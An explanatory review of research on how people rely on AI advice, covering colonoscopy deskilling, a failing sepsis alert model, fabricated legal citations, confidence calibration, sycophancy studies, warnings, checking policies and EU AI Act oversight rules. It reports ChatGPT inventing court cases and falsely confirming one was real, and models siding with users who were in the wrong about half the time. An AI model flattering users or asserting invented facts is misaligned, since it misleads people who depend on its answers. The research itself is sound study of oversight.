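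*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed doctors through a longer sequence and did not find the same decline. In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of five millimeters or more.

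| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse without it than at the start. Without that adjustment, a reader might conclude from the less experienced doctors' 36.3 percent that they had learned something from the AI.

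The Norwegian results do not refute the Polish finding, because they are still compatible with a decline from 28 to about 23 percent among the experienced doctors. The two studies also counted different things. The software mostly helps doctors find small adenomas, so they might lose some of their ability to spot growths under five millimeters, which the Norwegian measure would not show. The Norwegian doctors also went through the three phases in a fixed order, so changes over time could have hidden a loss as easily as they could have created the appearance of one in Poland. Skill loss from AI is plausible, but the evidence for it in colonoscopy is now mixed.

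### How reported failures came to light

An AI system can perform badly for years without its daily users seeing the problem clearly. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when outside researchers checked the model's alerts against the records of 38,455 hospital stays, it had flagged only 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms.

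Those rates imply about 66 cases of sepsis in every 1,000 stays. The model would flag 22 of them, miss 44, and raise about 159 false alarms. A doctor would notice many of the false alarms. She would also treat some patients whose sepsis the model had missed, but would have no particular reason to connect them with a missing alert. A hospital could have matched alerts with later diagnoses, as the researchers did, but someone had to decide it was worth doing.

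The evaluation doesn't show how many patients the model harmed. Doctors may have recognized most of the cases it missed, just as they would have without it. To find out whether they made omission errors, researchers would have to compare how quickly doctors recognized sepsis with and without the model.

A different flaw affected a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The same review describes an audit in which Obermeyer and colleagues studied 49,618 patients at one US hospital. The algorithm used past spending on a patient's care as a measure of illness. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it selected too few Black patients. When the researchers simulated replacing spending with a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

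Nobody could have seen this error in a single patient's score. A nurse who checked the score against the patient's spending would have found it accurate. To find the error, she would have needed to compare many patients with the same score and see whether they were equally ill.

False citations are different because one person can check a citation in minutes. In 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who had done the research asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real. A colleague signed the brief without looking up the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find them and told the court, and the judge later fined the passenger's two lawyers and their firm.

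The error surfaced because the opposing side had a good reason to check the brief. A report to a government department has no such reader. In 2025, the Australian arm of the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to one that cited nonexistent works. The firm could have looked up the references before delivering the report, and the department could have checked them before publishing it. An academic at the University of Sydney raised the alarm after noticing that the report credited a colleague with a book she had not written. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and refunded part of its fee.

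The error might have lasted much longer if the invented book had been attributed to someone that reader didn't know. Which errors get reported therefore depends partly on how they are discovered. Anyone can check whether a court decision exists, so an invented one is easy to expose and embarrassing to defend. A brief that misstates what the judge held in a real decision is harder to expose, and an argument that a lawyer left out because the AI didn't suggest it may leave no trace.

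Reports of such failures also lack a denominator, the number of times the same failure could have occurred. Suppose that courts identify 100 filings with invented citations in a year. If lawyers used AI for 10,000 filings and the courts caught every bad one, the failure rate was 1 percent. If lawyers used it for a million filings and the courts caught one bad filing in ten, there were 1,000 bad filings and the rate was 0.1 percent. The second case has 900 undetected bad filings, compared with none in the first, even though its failure rate is one-tenth as high.

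A rising number of reports is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges and opponents have started looking for invented cases. Medical negligence claims involving AI are also hard to interpret, because patients can bring them only if they learn that something went wrong and suspect that AI played a role. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to an opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*

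Courts could estimate the rate of invented citations by checking a random sample of filings. They would also need to know which lawyers had used AI, and to check filings prepared without it, because lawyers made citation mistakes before chatbots existed.

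## How an assistant's stated confidence changes what people believe

Courts could check a random sample of filings to estimate how often lawyers cite invented cases, but a lawyer with one brief needs to know which citations to doubt. As in the earlier example of routine and unusual cases, checking only the doubtful ones can be more worthwhile than checking everything. An assistant that stated its confidence in each answer could help people choose what to check, provided that the confidence was a good guide to accuracy and people read it correctly.

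### Calibration and discrimination

An assistant's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often its answers are right. For example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives at 80 percent confidence should be correct. Calibrated reliance, by contrast, describes how people use those answers.

Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first states 80 percent confidence in every answer, while the second uses two levels of confidence.

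| Assistant | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 100 | 80 (80%) | 0 points |
| Second | 98% | 50 | 49 (98%) | 0 points |
| Second | 92% | 50 | 31 (62%) | 30 points |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. It is zero for the first assistant and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = 15 points for the second.

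The second assistant is still more useful to someone deciding what to check, because 19 of its 20 errors are among the 50 answers it gave at 92 percent confidence. She could check only those. The first assistant's confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help her choose which answers to check.

The first assistant lacks discrimination, which means being more confident when right than when wrong. Researchers measure this by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, usually counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The first assistant scores 0.5 and the second 0.78. But the user will benefit from the second assistant's discrimination only if she realizes that an answer marked "92 percent" is more likely than usual to be wrong.

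### What readers learn from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how well language models and their readers could tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured each model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. By that measure, discrimination between right and wrong answers was about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 0.78 for a small version of GPT-4o.

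In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing, with a discrimination score of about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

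People also overestimated how often the models were right. This is weaker evidence of a general problem than their difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone with an accurate idea of how the models usually performed might have been too confident on these questions too.

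For another 179 people, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. The wording expressed low, medium or high confidence, for example by opening with "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and the explanation was long, short or left out. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

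Readers were less confident when the model expressed doubt. Steyvers and his co-authors then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence, using only the judgments where it did. In those judgments, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so when they doubted the model, they had no better way to choose an answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful seems to help mainly when people can check another source, as the tenant could by reading her lease.

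### Words, numbers and highlights

Small differences in wording can change how much people rely on an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) recounts a 2024 study in which Kim and colleagues found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on a model's wrong answers, and that an impersonal reference to uncertainty worked less well. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites other work from 2024 suggesting that people rely on answers with no expression of confidence even more than on answers that express certainty.

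Words like "possible" also convey probability imprecisely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites older experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. If a chatbot calls both a headache and a stroke "possible", the reader may therefore assign them different probabilities.

A number avoids that ambiguity, but a single number for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and two co-authors tested whether more detail helps.

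In one study, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared responses from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw one score for the whole response, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the less certain words highlighted in red. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

People who saw highlighted words agreed with the model more often than those who saw no uncertainty information. The other two displays did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also checked less using searches and links, perhaps because studying the scores felt like checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

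The highlighting may have failed because a model can give a word a low probability when several other words would have served equally well. If it writes "two months" where "sixty days" was just as likely, the highlight reflects uncertainty about phrasing rather than the length of the notice period. The experiment can't show whether detail itself was the problem, because the displays differed in how they estimated uncertainty as well as in design.

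### Figures that make people surer but no more accurate

A model's stated confidence can also mislead people when it is too high. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked five models yes-or-no reasoning questions and found that the models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points. Their stated confidence was still somewhat informative. When the three best models stated 100 percent confidence, they were right about 80 to 86 percent of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points for every 10-point drop in stated confidence, so answers given with 90 percent confidence were right only about 55 to 61 percent of the time.

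These models resemble the second assistant in the example, which said it was 92 percent confident but was right only 62 percent of the time. A reader who knew how steeply accuracy fell as stated confidence dropped could use the figures to decide what to check, but one who took the figures as actual accuracy would see little difference between 100 and 90 percent.

In a second experiment, people answered similar questions, stated their confidence and then could revise both. Before revising, some saw a model's answer, some saw its answer and stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. Seeing the answer, with or without the confidence figure, raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, and adding the figure did not significantly improve accuracy further. Participants initially overestimated their accuracy by about 4 points. The answer alone increased this overconfidence by 4.2 points, and the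 answer with the figure increased it by 7.6.

Answers that a model gave with a stated confidence of 80 to 90 percent made people more overconfident without making them more accurate. The participants who were least sure at the start gained the most accuracy and the most unwarranted confidence, while those who were most sure hardly changed.

This is consistent with the benefit that Steyvers and colleagues estimated from matching the wording to the model's confidence. Their readers saw wording that openly admitted doubt when the model's internal probability was low, whereas the people tested by Sun and colleagues saw high numbers even when the model was often wrong. Stating confidence seems to help when readers can recognize low confidence.

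### When the assistant takes the user's side

An assistant can also make people more certain by agreeing with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When forum members had judged the writer to be at fault, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

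How often an assistant sides with people who are wrong determines how much its support should reassure a user. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she was right in a quarrel. She has a friend who sides with 90 percent of people who are right and 10 percent of those who are wrong. If the friend sides with her, the chance that she was right rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 percent. If an assistant sides with 90 percent of people who are right and 51 percent of those who are wrong, its support raises the chance only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.51), or 64 percent. If she gives the assistant's support the same weight as her friend's, she will be much too sure that she was right.

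In one experiment, Cheng and her co-authors had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People whose actions the chatbot endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the chatbot's abilities about 8 percent more and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

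The researchers had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because they found that people often read neutral replies as support. The one-point difference could therefore come from endorsement making people surer, disapproval making them less sure, or both. Nobody knew who had been at fault in these conflicts, so the greater certainty was not necessarily a mistake. Greater certainty is easier to call a mistake in the two experiments with imaginary disputes, where most people had judged the user to be wrong and endorsement raised the ratings by 1.5 to 2 points.

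One of those experiments also varied whether the reply was labeled as written by an AI or by a person. People rated the same reply as less trustworthy when they thought an AI had written it, but it shifted their judgment of who was right about as much either way.

### Why 97 percent accuracy can mislead

Even if an assistant is nearly always right, it may matter whether its confidence is a good guide. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think so in *Humanity's First Exam*. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants.

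The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants of a question, they averaged 86 percent. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because if errors are independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four questions in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴).

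For the same reason, a user can easily overestimate such a model. If it gets about one answer in 33 wrong and she asks it 20 questions, there is about a 54 percent chance that every answer will be right. She may then conclude that she can trust it with this kind of task. She also can't rely on difficulty as a warning sign, because these models fail at some things that a child could do.

Telling her that the model is 97 percent accurate would correct her general impression but would not show her which answer to doubt. The first assistant in the example had the same problem, because it attached the same true figure to every answer.

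Kelly and colleagues chose their questions partly because at least one of five models had got them wrong in testing, so the results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in ordinary use. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so someone who asks only about text might see fewer failures. The tenant would want to be careful, though, if she uploaded a photograph of her lease.

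### When hedging does harm

Like a single accuracy figure, a hedge on every answer doesn't help people tell good answers from bad ones. People may also stop noticing the hedges.

When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to express its confidence, 59 percent of its expressions in Japanese were weak ones, such as "I think", compared with about 4 percent in English. They then showed bilingual people difficult geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English translation.

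So the extra hedging in Japanese protected people less than it might seem to. But hedges are common in Japanese conversation, and speakers may have learned to discount them long before using a chatbot. The experiment didn't test whether people grow used to an assistant that hedges too often.

If people do take constant hedging seriously, they can miss good advice. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, if hedging lowered the person's rate of switching to the AI's answer from 60 to 50 percent, she would avoid seven of the AI's errors but miss 27 corrections.

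Well-placed hedges help only a little if people respond by rejecting the advice, but they help much more if people check it. Suppose the AI hedges on half of the 70 wrong answers that would mislead her and on a tenth of the 270 right answers that would correct her. If she ignores the hedged advice, she avoids 21 errors and loses 16 corrections, for a net gain of five correct answers. If she instead checks those 62 answers against a reliable source, she gains about 32.

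People may also trust a system less when it reveals its uncertainty. Irlenbusch's survey describes a 2020 experiment on classifying film reviews, in which showing confidence scores or highlighting keywords could reduce trust when the model's reasoning seemed odd. But Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which moderate expressions of uncertainty increased trust.

### What developers ask of their models

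Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how they want their models to behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. For straightforward questions, OpenAI prefers a confident right answer to a hedged right one, and ranks a confident wrong answer last, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer. A model that hedged on everything would not meet either company's standard.

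Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code they don't want to learn to write. It compares trust in an AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is appropriate if the source is reliable and the person would trust it less if it became unreliable. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

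Anthropic's condition for appropriate trust is close to calibrated reliance. A model can't meet this condition alone, because it also depends on whether users learn about the model's errors, as the experiment by Jones and colleagues suggested.

Only tests can show how far the models achieve the aims in these documents. OpenAI's Model Spec had included guidance against sycophancy since February 2025. According to the 2025 preprint of the sycophancy study, the researchers tested 11 models between March and August of that year, two of them from OpenAI. Some of the models were older than the guidance, and most came from other companies, so the 51 percent average is weak evidence of whether the guidance worked. It does show that sycophancy was common in models people were using at the time.

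More recent figures suggest that overconfidence has persisted too. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's May 2026 results for a test of very hard academic questions. The four highest-scoring models listed had calibration errors of 38 to 51 points. Among them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 46 percent correctly and had an error of 51 points, about what a model with that score would get by claiming 97 percent confidence in every answer. The exam uses questions that earlier models had failed, so models are probably better calibrated on ordinary ones. Newer models may also have improved.

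Part of the difficulty may be that developers commonly train models on people's ratings of answers. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on such preferences may similarly favor long, convincing explanations. If so, developers who want well-calibrated answers may have to reward models for expressing doubt even when users would rather not hear it.

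## Tests of ways to make people check

Even a well-calibrated assistant is of little use to people who don't act on the uncertainty it reports, so researchers have also tested ways to make people check its advice. These methods can change how often people reject wrong advice, how often they accept right advice, and how long the work takes. A study that measures only the response to wrong advice can overrate a method that also makes people reject right advice or slows them down.

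If an employer frightens the person in the example of 1,000 decisions into never taking the AI's advice, her over-reliance rate falls from 60 percent to zero, but she is right in 700 cases instead of 820. Her reliance is not calibrated, because she is no better at telling good advice from bad. Ignoring the AI would help her if it were less accurate than she is, but her employer could then get the same result by switching it off.

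### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Warnings are very easy to give. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them in three experiments in which participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each picture of tissue contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which color was more common. An AI suggested a diagnosis for 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same fairly even mix of dark and light cells. Participants then diagnosed 25 more pictures without the AI.

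The table shows how often people misdiagnosed pictures with the mix that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read first | Errors with AI on | Errors with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| First | 80 percent of suggestions are correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | 20 percent of suggestions are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
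| Second | General warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning about errors and bias | 32% | 15% |
| Third | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to state the AI's error rate than its accuracy, but the evidence for this is thin. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who read that 20 percent of the suggestions were wrong did significantly better than those who read no figure, but only on the second half of the AI's errors. Their results did not differ significantly from those of students who read that 80 percent were right.

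In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning nearly halved the errors. In the third, with 243 people, the same warning had almost no benefit while the AI was on. It isn't clear why the results differed so much. Across both experiments, people followed about 24 percent of the wrong suggestions with the warning and 32 percent without it.

The warnings did not make people noticeably worse on the pictures where the AI was right, but participants could see for themselves that it was right. A warning might hurt performance more in a task where good advice is hard to recognize.

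People also kept making the AI's mistake after they stopped using it. In the third experiment, those who had used the AI without a warning misdiagnosed 24 percent of the relevant pictures when working alone, compared with 6 percent for people who had never used it. They seem to have learned a wrong rule from the AI rather than lost a skill through lack of practice. The researchers believe the warning protected people from this, because those who had read it did not differ significantly from those who had never used the AI. However, they did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the third experiment doesn't settle whether the warning helped. The unaided pictures also came right after the assisted ones, so nobody knows how long the effect would last.

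### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

An explanation could help people spot a wrong answer by showing where the AI made a mistake. It could also make them trust the AI more, whether or not the answer is right.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested this with 200 people who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how much particular features of the car contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time, and never told participants how well they were doing.

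Over the 12 tasks, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one about once on average and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice slightly lowered their scores. The correlations in the paper imply that people with explanations made about 1.14 harmful changes and 0.64 helpful ones, compared with about 0.85 and 0.56 for people without them. The group differences in both kinds of change could be due to chance.

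The paper's main finding links what people thought of the AI to how many harmful changes they made. Participants who saw explanations found the AI's reasoning somewhat clearer. People who found it clearer also tended to think the AI more competent and hold it more responsible for the result, and people with either view tended to make more harmful changes. But among people with similar views on both competence and responsibility, those who found the reasoning clearer made fewer harmful changes.

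The researchers estimated that, in standardized units, greater clarity directly reduced harmful changes by 0.255 but increased them by 0.211 through trust and by 0.217 through responsibility, for a net increase of 0.173. Seeing an explanation raised clarity by only 0.192, so its effect on harmful changes through clarity was about 0.192 × 0.173, or 0.03, which is tiny. Like the teachers who rated their grader, people gave these ratings after making their decisions, so they may have been justifying what they had done.

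The experiment therefore provides weak evidence that explanations increase acceptance of wrong advice, and no evidence that they reduce it. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports clearer harm in an experiment on screening new ideas. Narrative explanations made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's advice to reject ideas, including many that an expert panel thought should have gone forward.

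*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) suggests why explanations so often disappoint. It argues that an explanation helps people outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgment only if it makes the answer much easier to check. Suppose an AI's answer is that a maze has a way out, and its explanation is a drawing of the path. The user can check the path by tracing it, which is much quicker than solving the maze. If the path crosses a wall, she knows that it is wrong, but not whether the maze has another way out.

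Now suppose she wants to know which of three exits is nearest. Showing her only the path to the exit the AI recommends wouldn't help much, because she would still have to find the other two paths herself. The paper predicts that showing her the shortest path to each exit would help, because she could compare them.

A cheaper check is worth making more often. In the earlier example of a $500 error and a $10 check, checking pays until the AI is right 97.5 percent of the time. If an explanation cut the cost of the same check to $2, it would pay until the AI was right 99.5 percent of the time.

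Most explanations of real decisions don't work this way. Someone who learns that a car's age lowered the AI's estimate still can't tell whether the car is worth $15,000. The tenant would be better off if the chatbot told her which page of the lease contained the notice period, as long as she then read that page.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. In a strict version, the software shows the case but hides the AI's answer until the user has studied the evidence and recorded her own answer. It then shows the AI's answer and any explanation. If the two answers differ, she rechecks the evidence that could settle the difference and writes down why she is keeping or changing her answer before she makes the final decision.

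In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three milder designs in an experiment with 199 people. One asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion, another made people wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown an explanation. But they rated the most effective designs worst, and those who like effortful thinking benefited more. At work, staff might therefore resent such a design, and those least inclined to check the AI's suggestions might benefit least.

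Newer experiments suggest that deciding first is not enough. Everyone who judged the car prices gave an answer before seeing the AI's, and they still made more harmful changes than helpful ones. Matschak and colleagues recommend recording an independent judgment before people see the AI's explanation, but their experiment can't show whether this helps, because no group saw the AI's answer first.

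People may also stick with an answer once they have recorded it. In the study by Campagner and colleagues, the clinicians all diagnosed each case before seeing the AI's answer, and they rejected most of the corrections they needed. That study did not vary the order. The trial described in *From Tool to Teammate* did, and clinicians who decided first were no more accurate than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

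Recording a first answer may be more useful for finding cases worth checking. In the example of 1,000 decisions, the person and the AI disagree 340 times. If she settled every disagreement with a reliable source, she would be right in 970 cases instead of 820. In the other 30, she and the AI agree on a wrong answer, so no disagreement prompts her to check.

The gain comes from the source the person consults. At three minutes each, 1,000 first answers would take 50 hours, which could easily be more time than the AI saves, so the method seems best suited to decisions where a mistake would be serious.

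### When correcting an error takes extra work

Software can also discourage people from rejecting wrong advice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The same screen showed the original table and rules about which figures counted. Some participants only had to say whether the AI's figure was right. Others also had to type in the correct figure whenever they said the AI's was wrong.

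Each person checked ten figures. The researchers used the first three to give people a good or bad first impression of the AI, and measured performance on the other seven, four of which were wrong. People who had to supply the correct figure let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report* cites the experiment as evidence that people correct fewer errors when doing so takes extra effort.

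These participants also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, and the difference was not significant after statistical adjustment. The extra work made people reject fewer figures, whether correct or wrong, and a frightening warning might make them reject more, but neither would make them better at telling correct figures from wrong ones.

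Whether it is worse to miss an error or to change a correct figure depends on the workplace. If the AI were usually right, most figures would be correct, so a little reluctance to make changes might improve accuracy. But one missed error can do more harm than many needless corrections. Beck and colleagues suggest that if people are leaving too many errors uncorrected, one group could judge the figures while another corrects the ones they flag. The people judging would then have no reason to accept a doubtful figure just to avoid typing.

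Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Shaw and Nave got people to override more wrong answers by combining bonuses with immediate feedback, so perhaps the feedback helped. Whether people started with three wrong figures or three right ones also made no meaningful difference to how well they caught later errors. Nobody had told them which figures were right.

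How often people caught errors depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82 percent of slips such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules. Just 21 percent of participants accepted a correct figure that depended on a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. More effort would probably not have helped the rest, because they lacked the knowledge to judge the figure.

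A supervisor also could not have told from the time people spent whether their checking had succeeded. People averaged 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, and they averaged 55 seconds whether or not they judged the figure correctly.

### A checking policy for one office

Suppose an accounts department pays 2,000 invoices a month. An AI reads each one and suggests how much to pay, and a clerk approves the payment. One hundred are for large sums, and an error on one of these costs $5,000 on average. The other 1,900 are routine. Overpaying one costs $300, because the department rarely gets the money back, while underpaying one costs $20 for the apology and paperwork.

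The AI gets 4 percent of invoices wrong, though the manager doesn't know this. An ordinary check costs $10 and catches 80 percent of errors. Checking a large invoice is worth 0.04 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $160, which is more than the check costs, so clerks should check every large invoice. Even if the AI were wrong only 1 percent of the time, each check would be worth $40.

On the routine invoices, half the errors are overpayments, so the average error costs $160. A check is then worth only about $5, and checking all 1,900 would waste money. But if nobody checks any, the manager will learn about errors only from suppliers, who report underpayments much faster than overpayments.

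To find out what she is missing, she has software pick 200 of the month's routine invoices at random. A clerk works out the right payment from the purchase order and delivery record without seeing the AI's figure. This more careful check takes $20 worth of time and, in this example, catches every error. The table shows what she would typically find.

| | Reported by suppliers | Found in the sample of 200 | Estimate for all 1,900 | True number |
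|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underpayments | 36 | 4 | 38 | 38 |
| Overpayments | 2 | 4 | 38 | 38 |

Each month, suppliers' complaints revealed 36 of the 38 routine errors that cost $20 each, but only 2 of the 38 that cost $300 each. From the complaints alone, she would have estimated the monthly cost of routine errors at 36 × $20 + 2 × $300 = $1,320. The true cost is 38 × $20 + 38 × $300 = $12,160.

The sample gives only a rough estimate, since four overpayments in 200 invoices are compatible with anything from about 10 to 95 in all 1,900. But she can already be certain that suppliers don't report every overpayment, because they reported two and the sample alone contained four.

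She can also use the sample to decide where to look. Suppose three of the four overpaid invoices came with a credit note, which records money the supplier owes the company, and the AI ignored it. Credit notes accompany 190 of the routine invoices. If three quarters of all overpayments are on these invoices, the AI overpays about 15 percent of them, and an ordinary check on one is worth 0.15 × 0.8 × $300 = $36.

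Three cases are weak evidence, so she might first examine another 50 invoices with credit notes. If she finds seven or eight overpayments, the number expected at the same rate, clerks should start checking all 190. That would cost $1,900 a month and prevent about $6,840 in losses. The net saving of about $4,940 would cover the $4,000 cost of the original sample in the first month.

The invoices have to be chosen at random because people tend to pick cases that interest them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants planned how to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. At first, most wanted to regrade every test themselves. They also proposed focusing on borderline grades, on tests with zero or full marks, and on tests that were easy or fun to grade.

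Checking borderline grades is a sensible way to find errors that matter, since a point or two can decide whether a student passes, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the AI is wrong. If the manager's clerks picked 200 odd-looking invoices and found 30 errors, she couldn't conclude that the AI was wrong 15 percent of the time. She also wouldn't learn about errors on invoices that look ordinary.

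The check must draw on evidence the AI didn't produce. If the clerk compared the AI's figure with the AI's own summary of the invoice, a credit note the AI ignored could be missing from both. Hiding the AI's figure also keeps it from influencing the clerk. Checking this way takes more work than glancing at the screen, but she needs to do it for only 200 of the 1,900 invoices.

Real checkers still miss some errors, and the manager can measure what share they miss by planting a few errors of each kind. Suppose a sample contains ten errors with swapped digits and ten that break a payment rule, and her clerks catch them at the rates in the emissions experiment, 82 percent and 31 percent. They would find about eight of the first kind and three of the second. If she assumed they caught 82 percent of all errors, she would estimate 11 ÷ 0.82, or about 13 errors, instead of 20. With a separate catch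 rate for each kind, she would estimate 8 ÷ 0.82 + 3 ÷ 0.31, which is close to 20. She must remove the planted errors before anyone pays the invoices.

She should also tell the clerks what the sample found. The students tested by Jones and colleagues became more cautious about an always-wrong assistant only if they learned the right answers. She should repeat the sample regularly, especially after an update to the AI, because last year's error rate may no longer apply.

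### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the company must enable those people to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system's output, understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

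These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. These include recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

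People can be aware of automation bias and still miss errors. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, most participants said they had noticed mistakes, and those participants estimated on average that about 20 percent of the AI's suggestions were wrong (the true figure was 16.7 percent). Yet people who used the AI followed about a third of its wrong suggestions, on pictures that people without it almost always got right. A chatbot's errors also misled physicians who had received 20 hours of training on AI.

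Making people aware that an AI can be wrong can still help. The general warning helped in the second experiment, and people who have never heard this have little reason to check the AI. But they also need time, evidence and enough knowledge to recognize a mistake, which a warning doesn't provide.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) add in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider must enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs in the organization that uses the system. That organization must assign competent people to oversee the system, but the provider has little control over their workload or incentives. Even if a provider put a clear warning on every screen, a hospital could still give its doctors too little time to act on it.

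The EU AI Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The two people might also make the same mistake if both look at the AI's match first.

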